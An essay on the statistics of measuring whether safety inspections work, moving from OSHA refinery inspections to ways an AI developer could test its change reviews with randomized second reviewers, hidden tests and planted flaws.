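Serious accidents are so rare that it is hard to measure whether inspections reduce them. ISHN's *OSHA to step up refinery inspections* reports that accidental chemical releases had killed 52 American refinery workers in the 15 years before the inspection programme. At that rate, one would expect about 14 deaths in four years. The Texas City explosion alone killed 15, so one such accident could hide a large benefit from inspections, and four years without one could make inspections look effective even if they weren't.

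The number of cases a study needs follows from a standard formula. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in risk from *p*₁ to *p*₂, with the usual 5% chance of a false alarm, each of two equal groups needs roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Suppose a plant has a one in 1,000 chance of a major accident each year and good audits halve it. To detect that reduction, a study would need about 47,000 years of plant operation in each group, for example 4,700 audited and 4,700 unaudited plants followed for ten years.

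Regulators also send inspectors where they expect problems. OSHA chose refineries because they had suffered more fatal or catastrophic releases in 15 years than any other sector under the rule, according to its *Refinery NEP First Year Inspection Results* (2009). Accidents, complaints or referrals had prompted 73% of inspections before the programme. Simply comparing inspected sites with others would therefore show more accidents at the inspected sites and make inspections look harmful.

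Comparing the same site before and after a visit has the opposite bias. A plant inspected after an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, whatever the inspector does. *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance* found that injury rates tend to return toward their usual level over a few years.

### What AI developers could measure

An AI developer can study its own change reviews much more easily, because its systems already log changes and rollbacks. Suppose 2% of its routine changes need a rollback and a second reviewer would halve this. By the same formula, a study would need about 2,300 changes in each group, or roughly one month's work for those hundred developers.

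The developer could choose at random which changes get a second reviewer. Every change would still get its normal review, so the experiment wouldn't require leaving a dangerous change unchecked. Random assignment would also keep the riskiest changes from all ending up in one group, a problem that makes ordinary comparisons of reviewed and unreviewed changes misleading.

Rollbacks are a convenient measure but not an ideal one, because a team that monitors its product well may have more of them than a careless one. The developer can avoid this problem by storing every version of its models and filters and later running the same hidden tests on all of them. If a filter began to let through dangerous requests in March and nobody noticed until June, the developer could use the tests to find which change was responsible, whereas investigators of a chemical accident can't test the plant as it was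 three months earlier.

To test whether audits improve reviews, a company could audit its teams in random order over a year and compare those already audited with those still waiting. The results should come from logs and hidden tests, because audits uncover problems that would otherwise go unrecorded, which can make audited teams look worse. Teams that share tools or talk to one another will also pick up improvements before their own audits, making the effect look smaller than it is. Changes by the same team tend to resemble each other, so the study would need more changes than the standard sample-size formula for independent observations gives.

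A more direct method is for researchers to submit proposals with a deliberate flaw, such as a filter update that omits one language, and count how many the reviewers catch. The release tool would block these proposals even if a reviewer approved them. If reviewers caught 60 of 100 planted flaws before an audit and 75 of 100 equally difficult ones afterwards, a difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Researchers would also need to run the same test on teams that had not yet been audited, in case all teams were improving anyway.

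None of these designs would measure catastrophic harm directly. If one change in 100,000 led to a severe incident and better reviews halved that rate, a study would need about 4.7 million changes in each group to detect the difference. Researchers would have to measure smaller failures instead and assume that reviews that catch more of them also catch more of the dangerous ones. A developer could partly test this assumption by planting both ordinary coding errors and flaws related to severe risks, such as a tool that gives a model unsupervised network access.

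The developer's staff would run most of these studies and might publish only the favorable results. An outside researcher should therefore have a dated copy of the study plan before the first change enters the experiment, and should receive the logs regardless of the results.
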